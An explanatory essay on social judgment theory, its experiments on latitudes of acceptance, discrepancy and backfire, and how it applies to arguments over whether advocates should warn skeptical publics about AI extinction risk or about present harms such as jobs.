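# Social judgment theory and communicating AI risk to skeptical publics

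## What social judgment theory says: anchors, latitudes and ego-involvement

Social judgment theory is a theory from social psychology about how people respond to attempts to persuade them. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set it out in their 1961 book, *Social Judgment*. It holds that listeners compare a message with the view they already hold, and that how far apart the two seem determines whether the message changes their mind. The theory tries to explain why two people can hear the same speech and disagree about how radical it was, and what that disagreement means for persuasion.

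Many people who worry about advanced AI fear that it could kill everyone or permanently end human control. Social judgment theory bears on whether they should open with that claim or with one closer to what a skeptical audience already believes, such as that AI could take jobs.

Hovland had studied the effects of training films on American soldiers during the Second World War and then directed a long research program on attitude change at Yale. Shepard, in *Carl Iver Hovland*, a memoir of his former adviser, records that Sherif completed the 1961 book after Hovland died that April. Both men had been trying to explain conflicting results from studies that measured people's opinions after showing them persuasive messages. Some audiences moved toward the position in the message, some didn't move, and some moved the other way. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, a paper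 that grew out of a 1958 address, Sherif blamed much of the confusion on vague ideas of what an attitude is. Researchers usually gave each person a single score, which Sherif thought hid how the person sorted all the other positions on the issue into those they could tolerate and those they could not.

### From lifted weights to opinions

The model for this sorting came from psychophysics, the study of how people judge physical quantities such as weight or loudness. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958), had six male students lift concealed weights by pulling a handle and rate each one from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). The six weights ranged from 55 to 141 grams. In the first session, the students lifted them one at a time and used the six ratings about equally often. In nine further sessions, they lifted another weight,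 the anchor, before each one, and the experimenter told them to call the anchor a 6. The anchors ranged from 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, to 347 grams. Each student made 3,000 judgments.

With the 141-gram anchor, the students' ratings of the series shifted upward, toward the anchor, which is called assimilation. With more distant anchors, the students crowded their ratings of the same six weights into the lower part of the scale, away from the anchor, which is called contrast. All six students showed this pattern with only minor variation. Two smaller experiments, with four and three students, used anchors at or below the light end of the series and found the same reversal. Assimilation occurred only within a narrow range.

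Sherif and Hovland took from this the idea that a reference point can shift judgments toward itself or away from itself, depending on its distance from what is being judged. Sherif and colleagues wrote only that the effects of persuasive messages "may be" closely related to what happens with weights. The experiment makes the theory plausible but does not test it, because much of the step from weights to opinions is analogy. An experimenter who knows the weight in grams can tell when a judgment has shifted, but a political statement has no such true value, so Sherif proposed using the range of views current in a person's own group instead. The experimenter gave the students their anchor, whereas in the theory of persuasion people bring their own and misjudge the message's position. Nothing in the weight experiment corresponds to changing one's mind. Part of the contrast effect also has a simpler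 explanation, since anyone who has just learned that 347 grams counts as a 6 has good reason to call 141 grams a 3.

Sherif had other reasons to think that people judge differently when they care about the material. He cited an observation from 1908 that people rank weights by how heavy they are but pieces of music by how much they like them. In a study by Carolyn Sherif, his wife and collaborator, people sorted 100 numbered cards into as many groups as they wanted. They grouped bare numbers by convenient decimal steps, but when the same numbers had a dollar sign and stood for the price of a garment, the groups varied with the sorter's income and social standing.

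The word "anchor" has since acquired a second meaning, easily confused with Sherif's. In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, Chapman and Johnson (2000) review experiments in which people see an uninformative number before estimating a quantity. In the best-known case, the number came from a wheel of fortune, and people who saw a higher number gave higher estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Chapman and Johnson define this anchoring effect as assimilation, as distinct from contrast. They report that even absurd anchors produce it, as when considering the year 1215 affected people's guesses about when Einstein first visited the United States. In social judgment theory, the anchor is a person's conviction, more plainly called their "own position", and a message far enough from it produces contrast instead of assimilation.

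### The three latitudes

A person's own position is the stand on an issue that they find most acceptable, and they judge other stands against it. The **latitude of acceptance** contains all the positions the person finds acceptable, including their own. The **latitude of rejection** contains all the positions they find objectionable. The **latitude of non-commitment** contains the positions they neither accept nor reject.

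Discrepancy is the distance between a listener's position and the position in a message. Assimilation means judging a message to be closer to one's own position than it is, and contrast means judging it to be farther away than it is. Sherif expected assimilation when a message is close to the edge of the latitude of acceptance and contrast when it is well outside. He suspected that contrast helps explain the boomerang effect, in which people move away from the position a speaker urges.

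Ego-involvement is how far a person's stand on an issue is part of their sense of who they are and which groups they belong to. Sherif's example was a Baptist, who says "I am a Baptist" rather than that he has formed a positive opinion of a particular church and therefore prefers it. An outsider's disrespectful remark about the church hurts him in a way that a remark about a mere preference would not. Sherif expected people this involved in an issue to accept fewer positions on it and reject more.

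He and his collaborators tested that expectation during the 1956 presidential election, after using latitudes in an earlier study of prohibition in Oklahoma. They wrote nine statements, lettered A to I. Statement A was that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the country's interests, statement I was the same claim for the Democrats, and statement E was that it was hard to decide. Each participant received all nine statements on each of four sheets. They marked the statement most acceptable to them on the first sheet, any others they found acceptable on the second, the most objectionable statement on the third, and any others they found objectionable on the fourth. Any statements they left unmarked formed the latitude of non-commitment.

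The 406 participants came from three universities in the Southwest, and the researchers deliberately recruited young Republicans and Democrats who were campaigning that month. The overwhelming majority of students whose own position was one of the three most extreme on either side rejected more statements than they accepted. Students in the middle showed no such marked tendency. The chi-square statistic was 26.34, a value that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand times. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

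An earlier study of the same question had 300 college students, about a third of them Black, sort 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans, ranging from clearly favorable to openly hostile. In one session they had to use 11 categories. In another, about two weeks before or after, they could make as many or as few piles as they liked, which Sherif named the "own categories" procedure. Students who had bunched the statements at the extremes of the 11-category scale made only three or four piles when they could choose the number, and the biggest pile tended to be the one farthest from their own stand. The statements they moved were mostly the moderate ones, so a strong partisan hears a lukewarm remark as an opposing one. Another advantage of the procedure is that nobody asks participants how much they care, so they have less occasion to give the answer that looks best.

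### Nine statements about AI

The four-sheet method is easy to apply to other subjects. The table shows an invented scale for opinions about the danger of AI, with answers from two invented people. Ana seldom thinks about AI. Ben has worked at an AI company for ten years and hears warnings about the technology as attacks on people like him.

| Statement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI will never be a serious danger. | neither | neither |
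| B. AI will cause minor problems, which its makers will fix. | accepts | accepts |
| C. AI will do some real harm, but no more than earlier technologies did. | own position | own position |
| D. AI will do enough harm to workers and children to need strict laws. | accepts | rejects |
| E. AI could cause a disaster that kills thousands of people. | neither | rejects |
| F. AI could one day escape human control, though this is unlikely. | neither | rejects |
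| G. There is a substantial chance that AI will permanently end human control. | neither | rejects |
| H. Building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will probably kill everyone. | rejects | rejects |
| I. Building superintelligence will kill everyone. | rejects | rejects |

Ana rejects two statements and has no settled view on four, while Ben rejects six and has no settled view on one. A survey that asked only for the statement closest to each person's view would miss this difference. It would record C for both, give each a score of 3 out of 9, and count them as equally skeptical.

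Suppose a speaker argues for statement E, which is two steps from C for both listeners, so the discrepancy is the same. E is one step past the last statement Ana accepts, and the theory predicts that she will hear it as milder than it is, perhaps as a call for ordinary safety rules. Ben is likely to hear something closer to H, another prophecy of doom. He would also reject D, which a speaker might have expected him to accept. Sherif, in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology* (1970), made the same point with a diagram of three people who held the same position but had different latitudes. He argued that a message's distance from the edge of the latitude of acceptance describes its discrepancy better than its distance from the person's own position.

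The method also assumes that people with different views agree on the order of the statements, but on AI they might not. Someone could accept G and reject D because they fear losing control of superintelligence and think that laws about jobs and chatbots are a distraction. For that person, the nine statements do not form a single line, so a speaker learns little from counting the steps between them.

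### Separating involvement from extremity

In Sherif's 1970 formulation, people are more ego-involved, and harder to persuade, the larger their latitude of rejection and the smaller their latitude of non-commitment. By that definition, Ben is more involved than Ana. But if the size of the latitudes defines involvement, it cannot also be evidence that involved people have wide latitudes of rejection. That claim needs an independent measure of involvement, which was hard to find in the early studies. The students with extreme views in 1956, for example, included many campaign workers, so their involvement was hard to separate from their partisan opinions and group membership.

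A later sorting study of 317 students has the same problem. In *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* (1968), LaFave and Sherif asked students at a segregated Black university, members of a white Southern fraternity and white students from ordinary classes to sort 25 statements about racial integration. Only 7 percent of the Black students made five or more piles, compared with 23 percent of the fraternity members and 36 percent of the other white students. The fraternity results answered one criticism of the first sorting study by showing coarse sorting on the segregationist side too. But the researchers inferred involvement largely from group membership, so the results cannot show whether involvement, a shared stand or membership itself produced the coarse sorting.

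Markley, in *Latitude of Rejection* (1971), raised a more basic objection, that the nine-statement scale would make people with extreme positions look intolerant even if they were not. He imagined three equally tolerant people. Each accepts statements up to one step from their own position, is noncommittal about the next two steps in either direction and rejects the rest. A person whose own position is A, at the end of the scale, rejects five statements, while a person at C rejects three and a person at E, in the middle, rejects two. The person at A also rejects more statements than they accept, and the person at E does not, so the scale alone could produce a difference like the one found in 1956 between students at the ends and students in the middle. Markley concluded that researchers should compare latitudes of rejection only among people with the same own position, as Ana and Ben have.

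Carolyn Sherif replied in *Comment on Interpretation of latitude of rejection as an 'artifact'* (1972) that the method had never assumed equal steps between statements. She also had data that Markley's geometry could not explain. Substantial numbers of moderates rejected five or more of the nine statements, and politically active moderates rejected more than inactive ones. This is good evidence that something besides extremity widens the latitude of rejection, but it doesn't show how much of the 1956 difference came from the shape of the scale. Not every test found the expected link between extremity and latitudes, either. *Attitude Extremity and Latitudes of Acceptance, Rejection and Indifference*, a 1969 study of 87 male students, confirmed some of the theory's predictions and contradicted others, and the results varied with the measure of extremity.

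*Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* (1973), by Carolyn Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to separate people's involvement in an issue from their position on it. It reports five studies. One began with 20 Indian students in the United States, all favorable toward India. The researchers judged involvement by behavior, comparing ten publicly committed nationalists with ten students who took no part in Indian affairs. Asked to sort 50 statements about India, the nationalists rejected 30 on average and the others 15. The nationalists were noncommittal on fewer than 4, the others on about 13. Based on these differences, the researchers classified 67 more students, counting as highly involved anyone who rejected more than half of the statements. The highly involved students were no more favorable toward India than the rest, but they sorted the statements into fewer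 piles and ranked the nation higher among their personal concerns.

In another of the five studies, an observer spent 14 months in a high school and identified seven groups of friends among the senior girls. The observer ranked the groups by how much they cared about personal appearance. Later the girls sorted drawings of clothes and hairstyles into piles. The groups that cared most made the fewest piles, and the two rankings correlated at 0.93, though seven groups is a small sample for a correlation.

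The study closest to persuasion used students with moderate positions, which largely rules out extremity as an explanation. They read short texts opposing their views on four topics. Two were involving, one about men's careers and one about women's relations with others. The other two were the historical merits of General von Hindenburg and the prospects of an unknown comedian. On the involving topics, the share of students who shifted toward the text was 22 to 25 percentage points higher than the share who shifted after reading something irrelevant. On Hindenburg and the comedian, it was 45 to 50 points higher. Sherif and colleagues acknowledged that the students may instead have shifted more on these two topics because they knew little about them and learned something from the texts.

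## How far a message can stand from its audience and still persuade

Social judgment theory predicts that, up to a point, a speaker changes people's views more by advocating a position further from their own. Sherif and colleagues gave the example of someone who expects peaceful atomic power to be feasible in 5 years. If this person hears that experts think it will take at least 10, they may revise their estimate to 6 or 7. They would hardly have moved so far if the experts had said five and a half. The theory also predicts that beyond a certain distance, the change will shrink and perhaps turn into a boomerang effect.

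First Look's *Social Judgment Theory*, a summary for communication students, gives the usual version of the theory, in which a message changes people's attitudes more the further it is from their own view, until it enters their latitude of rejection. Ana rejects only statements H and I, so G, a substantial chance that AI will permanently end human control, should move her most. Ben rejects everything from D onward, so any message more worried than his own view should move him little or push him away.

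Other accounts of the theory put the turning point closer to the listener's own position. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) describes persuasion as growing less likely once a message leaves the latitude of acceptance, which would make D the best choice for Ana. *The Effects of Source Credibility and Ego Involvement on Attitude Change* (Scileppi, 1973) presumes that messages in the latitude of non-commitment have no effect. These accounts agree about H and I but not about E, F and G, the statements on which Ana has no settled view. People who have thought little about AI may have no settled view on much of the scale.

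The theory is also vague about what happens past the turning point. Cohen (1971), in *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm*, translated it into several mathematical models. In some, the boomerang keeps growing with distance. In others it levels off or fades, and in one, attitude change shrinks toward zero without a boomerang. An experiment that found no boomerang would therefore refute only some versions of the theory.

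### Prohibition in Oklahoma

Hovland, Harvey and Sherif tested these ideas between 1952 and 1954 in Oklahoma, where people were still fighting over prohibition, and published the results in 1957. *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue* describes two very different camps. Distillers led the "wets", who opposed the dry laws, and gathered support from business, veterans' and political groups during each campaign. The "drys" had lasting organizations such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union.

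Participants marked their latitudes on a list of nine statements, received a message about prohibition, and then showed where they thought it stood on the same list. Sherif reported that moderates with broad latitudes of acceptance judged a message near the middle of the scale differently from people with extreme views and narrow latitudes. The pattern resembled the one found with lifted weights, with assimilation at short distances and contrast at long ones.

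The results on persuasion are harder to interpret. Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, summarizes them as a curve, with the most change at moderate distances and little when the message was very close to the listener's view or very far from it. But the researchers were comparing different kinds of people. A temperance campaigner who hears an anti-prohibition message is farther from it than a moderate is, but is also more involved in the issue, probably has more counterarguments, and is surrounded by friends who would notice a change of mind. Any of these differences could explain why the campaigner isn't persuaded. For this reason, Johnson and Eagly left the study out of their review of research on involvement.

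### Trusted sources

A better test is to give similar people messages at different distances from their own views. Bochner and Insko did this in 1966 with advice about sleep, a subject on which most people start with similar views. Their messages recommended anything from eight hours a night to none, and they attributed the advice to either a highly credible source or a less credible one. With the less credible source, opinion change rose with discrepancy and then fell, while with the highly credible source it rose in a straight line. Nemecek points out that even the highly credible source lost much of its effect at the most extreme recommendation, though the drop was not statistically significant.

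Bochner and Insko were following up a 1963 experiment by Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith, who had explained the role of credibility with the theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict, for instance when someone they respect contradicts them. They can relieve it by changing their own mind, changing the speaker's mind, finding others who agree with them, or deciding that the speaker is not worth listening to. A person alone with a written or broadcast message can't argue back or consult friends, so they can only change their own mind or dismiss the speaker. The more extreme the claim, the easier it is to dismiss the speaker, unless the speaker's standing is very high. As this account predicts, Aronson and colleagues found that a moderately credible source was most persuasive at moderate distances from the audience's view, while a highly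 credible one was not significantly less persuasive at large distances.

Social judgment theory can also explain these results. In a later version, Sherif proposed that a credible source widens the listener's latitude of acceptance, which moves the turning point outward. So the sleep experiment can't settle which theory is right. The theories differ over whether the listener misjudges the message's position, as in Sherif's account, or thinks less of the speaker, as in the dissonance account.

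Sherif also expected a speaker's credibility to matter only for people with little involvement, since involved people judge by their own standard. If so, a distinguished speaker would do more to win over Ana than Ben. The evidence for this is thin. Scileppi gave 190 college students a message under high or low credibility and high or low involvement, and could not confirm that either factor affected how far the students' views moved.

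Discrepancy might matter only because messages far from people's views are also unexpected. Advice to go without sleep, for example, differs both from what most people believe and from what they expect anyone to say. A 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed that expectations affect persuasion. A convicted mobster was more persuasive when he argued for giving law enforcement more power than when he argued for less, because he was speaking against his own interest. Nemecek tested whether surprise explained the effect of discrepancy in a study of 183 students at a small college, varying discrepancy while holding surprise constant, then varying surprise while holding discrepancy constant. He had predicted that the effect of discrepancy would disappear, but it remained.

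### Experiments that found a straight line

Several experiments found no turning point. In a 1960 study by Zimbardo, students who learned that a close friend disagreed with them changed their opinions most when the disagreement was largest. Cohen showed participants videotapes in which members of an imaginary drama club described one another. Participants' opinions of the person described moved a constant fraction of the way toward the description, whatever they thought of the speaker. *A Metric Multidimensional Examination of Social Judgment Predictions* (Marlier, 1976) used a finer measure than the nine statements and found that opinion change grew mainly in proportion to the change advocated. Participants' errors in placing the messages also grew along a shallow straight line instead of the predicted curve.

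Sherif replied in 1970 that such conflicting results make sense once researchers account for how involving the topic is, who is speaking, and how clear the message is. Cohen similarly conceded that if his own participants cared little about an imaginary drama club, even the strongest description may have fallen within their latitude of acceptance, where the theory predicts a straight line anyway.

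This defense is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Its defenders can take a curve as evidence that some messages reached the latitude of rejection, and a straight line as evidence that none did. To rule out such after-the-fact explanations, a researcher has to measure each person's latitudes first and use them to predict that person's turning point.

### A formula for discounting distant messages

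In 1983, Fink and colleagues proposed a formula that produces a turning point without using latitudes. It treats a person's new opinion as a weighted average of their old opinion and the message, with the message losing weight the more distant it seems:

R = (w₀s₀ + wΔs) / (w₀ + wΔ), where Δ = e^(−γψ)

Chung and Fink added an expression for how distant a message seems in 2020:

ψ = kD / P

The symbols have these meanings:

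- s₀ is the listener's position before the message, s is the position in the message, and R is the listener's position afterward.
- w₀ is the weight of the listener's existing opinion, and w is the weight the message would have without any discount. A more credible speaker has a larger w.
- Δ is the fraction of the message's weight that remains after the discount.
- ψ is psychological discrepancy, or how far away the message seems to the listener.
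- γ is a positive number that sets how quickly weight falls as ψ rises.
- D is the actual distance between s and s₀.
- P is the listener's "perspective", the width of the range of positions they take into account.
- k is a positive constant.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and would give a speaker's estimate the same weight as their own (w₀ = w = 1). Suppose also that γk/P is 0.04, so each additional point of distance removes about 4 percent of the message's remaining weight. If the speaker says 20 percent, the distance is 15 points and Δ is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The listener's new estimate is (5 + 0.55 × 20) / 1.55, or about 10.3 percent, a rise of 5.3 points. The table shows the effect of this message and two bolder ones, both from this speaker and from one the listener trusts more (w = 3).

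| Speaker's estimate | Distance (D) | Weight remaining (Δ) | Shift, w = 1 | Shift, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 0.55 | 5.3 points | 9.3 points |
| 35% | 30 | 0.30 | 6.9 points | 14.2 points |
| 95% | 90 | 0.03 | 2.4 points | 6.8 points |

The 95 percent message calls for the largest change in opinion but produces the smallest. With these numbers, the ordinary speaker would persuade most by saying about 37 percent and the trusted one by saying about 45 percent, so credibility moves the turning point further from the audience's position, as in the sleep experiment. The trusted speaker's 95 percent message also persuades more than the ordinary speaker's 20 percent message. Under this formula, no message can backfire, because an average of two positions always lies between them.

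If something makes the listener consider a wider range of estimates, the perspective, P, increases and every message seems closer. Doubling P in the example would raise the effect of the ordinary speaker's 35 percent message from 6.9 to 10.6 points.

Fink and colleagues tried to widen people's perspective by giving them an extreme message before a moderate one. As they predicted, the moderate message seemed less distant after the extreme one, and the two messages together changed opinions more in that order than in reverse. Their estimates of γ were less consistent, at 0.015 (standard error 0.004) for people who received two messages and 0.004 (standard error 0.003) for people who received one. The second estimate is uncertain enough that people who receive a single message may not discount it at all.

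### Misjudging a message or giving it less weight

Contrast alone cannot explain why distant messages fail. If a listener hears a 35 percent estimate as 60 percent but gives it the same weight, the average of that figure and the listener's own estimate rises, and the message becomes more persuasive. For contrast to reduce persuasion, it must also lead the listener to give the message less weight. But people can also give less weight to a message whose position they understand accurately.

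*Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change* (Huang, Fink and Cai, 2021) tested whether distance affects the weight of a message, its perceived position, or both. In an online study, 448 people sentenced a fictitious bank robber. They first read a guideline recommending 10 years, which gave nearly everyone a similar starting point. They then read that the longest past sentence for the crime was 15, 30 or 50 years, a figure the study varied to change their perspective. The message was that a judge had given this robber 15, 30 or 50 years. After reading it, participants chose a sentence again. They also rated how harsh the judge's decision was, which measured its perceived position, and how important, fair and convincing it was, which measured its weight.

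The average sentence rose from 10.2 to 14.3 years, although the median stayed at 10. Participants' final sentences rose and then fell as the judge's sentence grew longer, as both Sherif and the formula would predict. The overall trend was still upward, so the most extreme sentence moved participants farther than the mildest one. Learning of a longer past maximum also made participants choose longer sentences. This effect supports the idea of perspective more directly than the order of two messages does, because these participants heard only one judge.

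Huang and colleagues then fitted four versions of the formula to the final sentences. The version in which distance reduces only the weight of the message fitted best. Another version fitted almost as well by keeping the weight constant and changing the perceived position instead. It gives Sherif's account little support, because it moves the perceived position toward the listener, whereas contrast moves it away. A version in which distant messages both lose weight and seem more extreme is closer to his account, but it fitted less well.

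In their ratings, participants gave less weight to more distant sentences, but distance and perspective did not combine in the way the formula requires. There was also some evidence that the judge's sentence seemed harsher as psychological discrepancy grew, which is consistent with contrast. That result disappeared when the researchers included the 45 people they had excluded.

On balance, the experiment is evidence against contrast as the main reason distant messages fail, but it is not decisive, partly because it gave contrast little chance to operate. A sentence of 50 years is hard to mistake for one of 70, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a vaguer message, such as "a very long sentence", might have produced more misjudgment. Many warnings about AI are that vague. Still, a speaker who only wants to know how much to ask for needs the curve relating distance to persuasion more than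 the mechanism behind it, and the curve does not depend on contrast.

### How often messages backfire

In the same experiment, only 15 of the 448 participants ended up farther from the judge's position than they had started. Of these, 5 had read the 50-year sentence, 3 the 30-year one and 7 the 15-year one. If extreme messages cause boomerangs, most of the 15 should have read the 50-year sentence. Some of them may just have given a slightly different answer the second time. But the theory predicts boomerangs mainly among highly involved people, and few people have strong feelings about a fictitious bank robber.

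Research on involvement shows that highly involved people more often resist a message than move further from its position. Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, separated three kinds of involvement. When an issue touched people's lasting values, which is closest to what Sherif meant by ego-involvement, highly involved people changed less than others. When it affected a goal of theirs, such as passing an exam their university might introduce, they changed more than others in response to strong arguments and, less consistently, changed less in response to weak ones. When they were concerned with the impression they would make, they changed slightly less. A warning about lost jobs might touch a listener's values, practical interests or both, so knowing that the listener cares a great deal is not enough to predict the response.

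People who are more involved in an issue can change their views less than others do and still move toward an opposing message. In a 1968 experiment by Sereno, described by Scileppi, both highly involved and less involved participants moved toward a message that contradicted their beliefs, and the less involved moved farther. The students in the study by Carolyn Sherif and colleagues also moved toward the opposing texts, even on the involving topics.

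Larger studies of political opinion have looked for boomerangs and found very few. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter gave more than 10,100 people factual corrections on 52 issues, many of them sharply partisan, and found no correction that made people believe the false claim more strongly. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock ran three survey experiments that presented evidence and arguments against people's existing views. They found no backlash, even under conditions chosen to encourage it. This second study is the closer parallel, because accepting a factual correction may be easier than accepting that a technology could kill everyone. Both studies measured average effects in groups, so they could have missed a small number of people moving away among a larger number moving closer.

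The clearest exception is a speaker the audience distrusts. Cohen found that earlier experiments had usually produced no boomerang, but that one had appeared when the source had very little credibility. He suggested that listeners who think a speaker is incompetent will probably ignore the message, while those who suspect a hidden motive may move in the opposite direction. On that view, Ben would be more likely to harden his position if he thought the speaker wanted to ruin his company than if he found the prediction far-fetched.

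## The argument for starting close to a skeptical audience, and the case against it

Textbooks turn social judgment theory into advice for speakers. A First Look advises them to pick a message at the edge of what the audience accepts or has no settled view on, and to expect progress in small steps. With Ana, a speaker would first find out her latitudes, then argue for the most worried statement she does not reject, and repeat the process once her position had moved.

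This advice does little to help a speaker who faces Ben, since the most worried message he accepts is the one he already believes. A First Look makes two other suggestions that might help: an ambiguous message sometimes works better than a clear one, and the largest and most lasting changes of attitude come when people change their reference groups, the groups whose views they measure their own against. Ben might change his mind after taking a job among people who worry about AI, regardless of what any speaker had told him.

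### Why some advocates avoid extinction

Advice for AI campaigners often sounds similar but draws on other psychology. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to begin with present-harm messages, which concern harms that people already see or expect soon, particularly to jobs and children. They give three reasons why extinction messages, which warn that AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control, fail to rouse the public, but none of the three is distance from the listener's own position.

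One reason is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding tighter to their worldview and dismissing the reminder. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth. The fear of superintelligence often depends on the expectation that AI systems will help build better AI systems, faster and faster, which feels unrealistic to someone who expects steady progress. The last is that people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* supply some images, but they also make the danger look like entertainment.

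Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it holds for AI. The point about death also fits poorly with two of their own examples. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with moving public opinion, although it reminded viewers of death on an enormous scale. They attribute its success to the many people who still remembered the Second World War, which explains how viewers could relate the film to their own experience but not why it worked despite reminding them of death. The AI stories they find most powerful, about teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, are also reminders of death. If their advice works, the reason is more likely to be personal relevance than the avoidance of such reminders.

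Some contributors to online forums about AI safety instead advise keeping the warning but dropping its strangest details. One newcomer recalled dismissing the whole subject as stupid after reading about AI that rapidly makes itself superintelligent and about the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. The newcomer took a second look because of an essay that still warned that AI could be dangerous, but from premises that were easier to believe. It argued only from the speed, memory and planning ability of computers, and left out self-improvement, advanced nanotechnology and superhuman powers of manipulation.

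Even ControlAI, a group that campaigns openly about extinction, advises its supporters to "Start Where They Are". Its guide *Talking to friends and the public* recommends opening with something the listener already cares about, such as the environment. The sample script then moves straight to the claim that humanity might not get a second chance with AI.

### The argument in five premises

In the terms of social judgment theory, the case for starting close to a skeptical audience would run as follows:

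1. Listeners judge a message by its distance from their own position.
2. Messages in the latitude of rejection fail or backfire.
3. For skeptics, extinction messages fall in the latitude of rejection.
4. Present-harm messages do not.
5. Agreement about present harms leads people to accept the danger of extinction, or is enough to produce good policy without it.

The experiments described earlier give the first two premises mixed support. Messages very far from the audience's position are often less persuasive, but they rarely backfire unless the audience distrusts the speaker. The other three premises are about AI, so social judgment theory cannot establish them.

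It is plausible that skeptics like Ben reject extinction messages. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, reports that most people first respond to the subject with "ridicule, denial and disbelief". But first reactions to an unfamiliar idea may not last, and PauseAI adds that fear often sets in only after long thought.

Extinction messages also vary in the strength of their claims. Ana, for example, rejects only the two most confident warnings on the scale. To apply the theory, a campaigner would need to know how many skeptics resemble Ana and how many resemble Ben. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor the forum writers measured anyone's latitudes.

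### Soares's case for speaking plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that advocates badly underestimate how many people will listen to the strong claim. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wants people to name the danger they actually fear, and objects when someone who fears superintelligence talks about bioterrorism because it seems more palatable. He also wants them to speak without embarrassment, because listeners notice a speaker's shame and treat the idea as shameful. Speakers can point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern. They don't have to be rude, and Soares is happy for them to tell senators they need not agree.

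Part of his evidence is a dinner with an elected official. The boldest warning the other guests offered was that AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The exchange shows that advocates can misjudge their audience, but not that blunt warnings persuade skeptics, since the official wasn't one. According to social judgment theory, this kind of mistake can backfire, because a message milder than the listener's own view makes the listener less worried if it has any effect.

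The endorsements for the book are better evidence, because some came from readers who had been skeptical. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one cited lack of time, and the other was Jack Shanahan, a retired general. Soares quotes Shanahan's endorsement in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but allowed that this might be a failure of imagination and called for prudent steps against the worst outcomes. The book had not convinced him, but it had not driven him away. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and one person who replied to Soares pointed out that endorsements gathered for publicity are unlikely to be a representative sample.

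*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that ControlAI talked about extinction despite advice to focus on current issues. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign on superintelligence, extinction and binding regulation. An open extinction message can therefore gain support from many politicians, but these figures don't show how many of them were skeptical at first or whether a campaign about jobs would have done better.

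Several people who replied to Soares had doubts about his advice on tone. A commenter called Buck thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience finds it contentious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Buck prefers to state the concern plainly while signaling which parts are easier to accept. For example, it is easier to believe that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what people have. Another commenter warned that if a speaker makes very radical demands, the audience may dismiss them as a crank before they mention the Nobel laureates.

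They also disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had urged its drafters to write openly about extinction, and one of them took the veto as proof that even the mild version was too controversial. Soares noticed that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He thought a mild bill encourages that view, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. Buck answered that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and asked whom it could have won over. Soares conceded that the outcome fitted both interpretations. He also recalled expecting an explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said this might be hindsight.

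Whatever would have happened to the bill, Soares is right that listeners treat the size of a request as evidence of how serious the speaker thinks the problem is. Social judgment theory leaves this out. A speaker who asks for little to stay close to the audience may convince them that the danger is small.

### A smaller step or a different subject

Many skeptics probably accept some messages about AI's present harms, although people like Ben may not. It is less clear what a speaker gains when skeptics accept one.

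A latitude is a range of positions on a single issue. Eight hours of sleep, six hours and none all lie on one scale, so a speaker who moves someone from eight hours to seven has brought them closer to six. The claims that AI will take people's jobs and that AI could kill everyone do not lie on one scale. A listener can become certain of the first without moving toward the second. This problem is hard to see in the nine statements about AI because they place harm to workers between minor problems and a disaster that kills thousands, as if these differed only in degree.

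A reader named Eugene Norman drew a related contrast with climate change in a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He argued that future climate damage is an acceleration of present damage, whereas today's AI need not lead to superintelligence. The blog's author disagreed. Whoever is right, someone who shares Norman's view can accept every present harm of AI and still reject the claim that it poses an extinction risk.

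A true smaller step would be a reason for believing the larger claim. "Developers do not fully understand these systems" is one, and a speaker could build on it:

- Developers do not fully understand the AI systems they make.
- They therefore cannot be sure what a much more capable system would try to do.
- If a system far more capable than people tried to do something harmful, people might be unable to stop it.

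A listener who accepts only the first line has still accepted part of the case for extinction risk. The same is true of some messages about jobs. A worker who believes that AI will soon do almost every job better than people has accepted a premise of the extinction argument, but one who thinks employers will use mediocre AI as an excuse for layoffs has not, and may have concluded that the technology is overrated.

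Ambiguous wording can make these steps look easier than they are. In one online discussion, an advocate was surprised at how readily people accepted the phrase "could lose control over" in reference to AI. Someone replied that most people would take it to mean that companies and governments control AI and ordinary people do not. If so, the listeners were assimilating the message and had agreed only with a complaint about powerful institutions.

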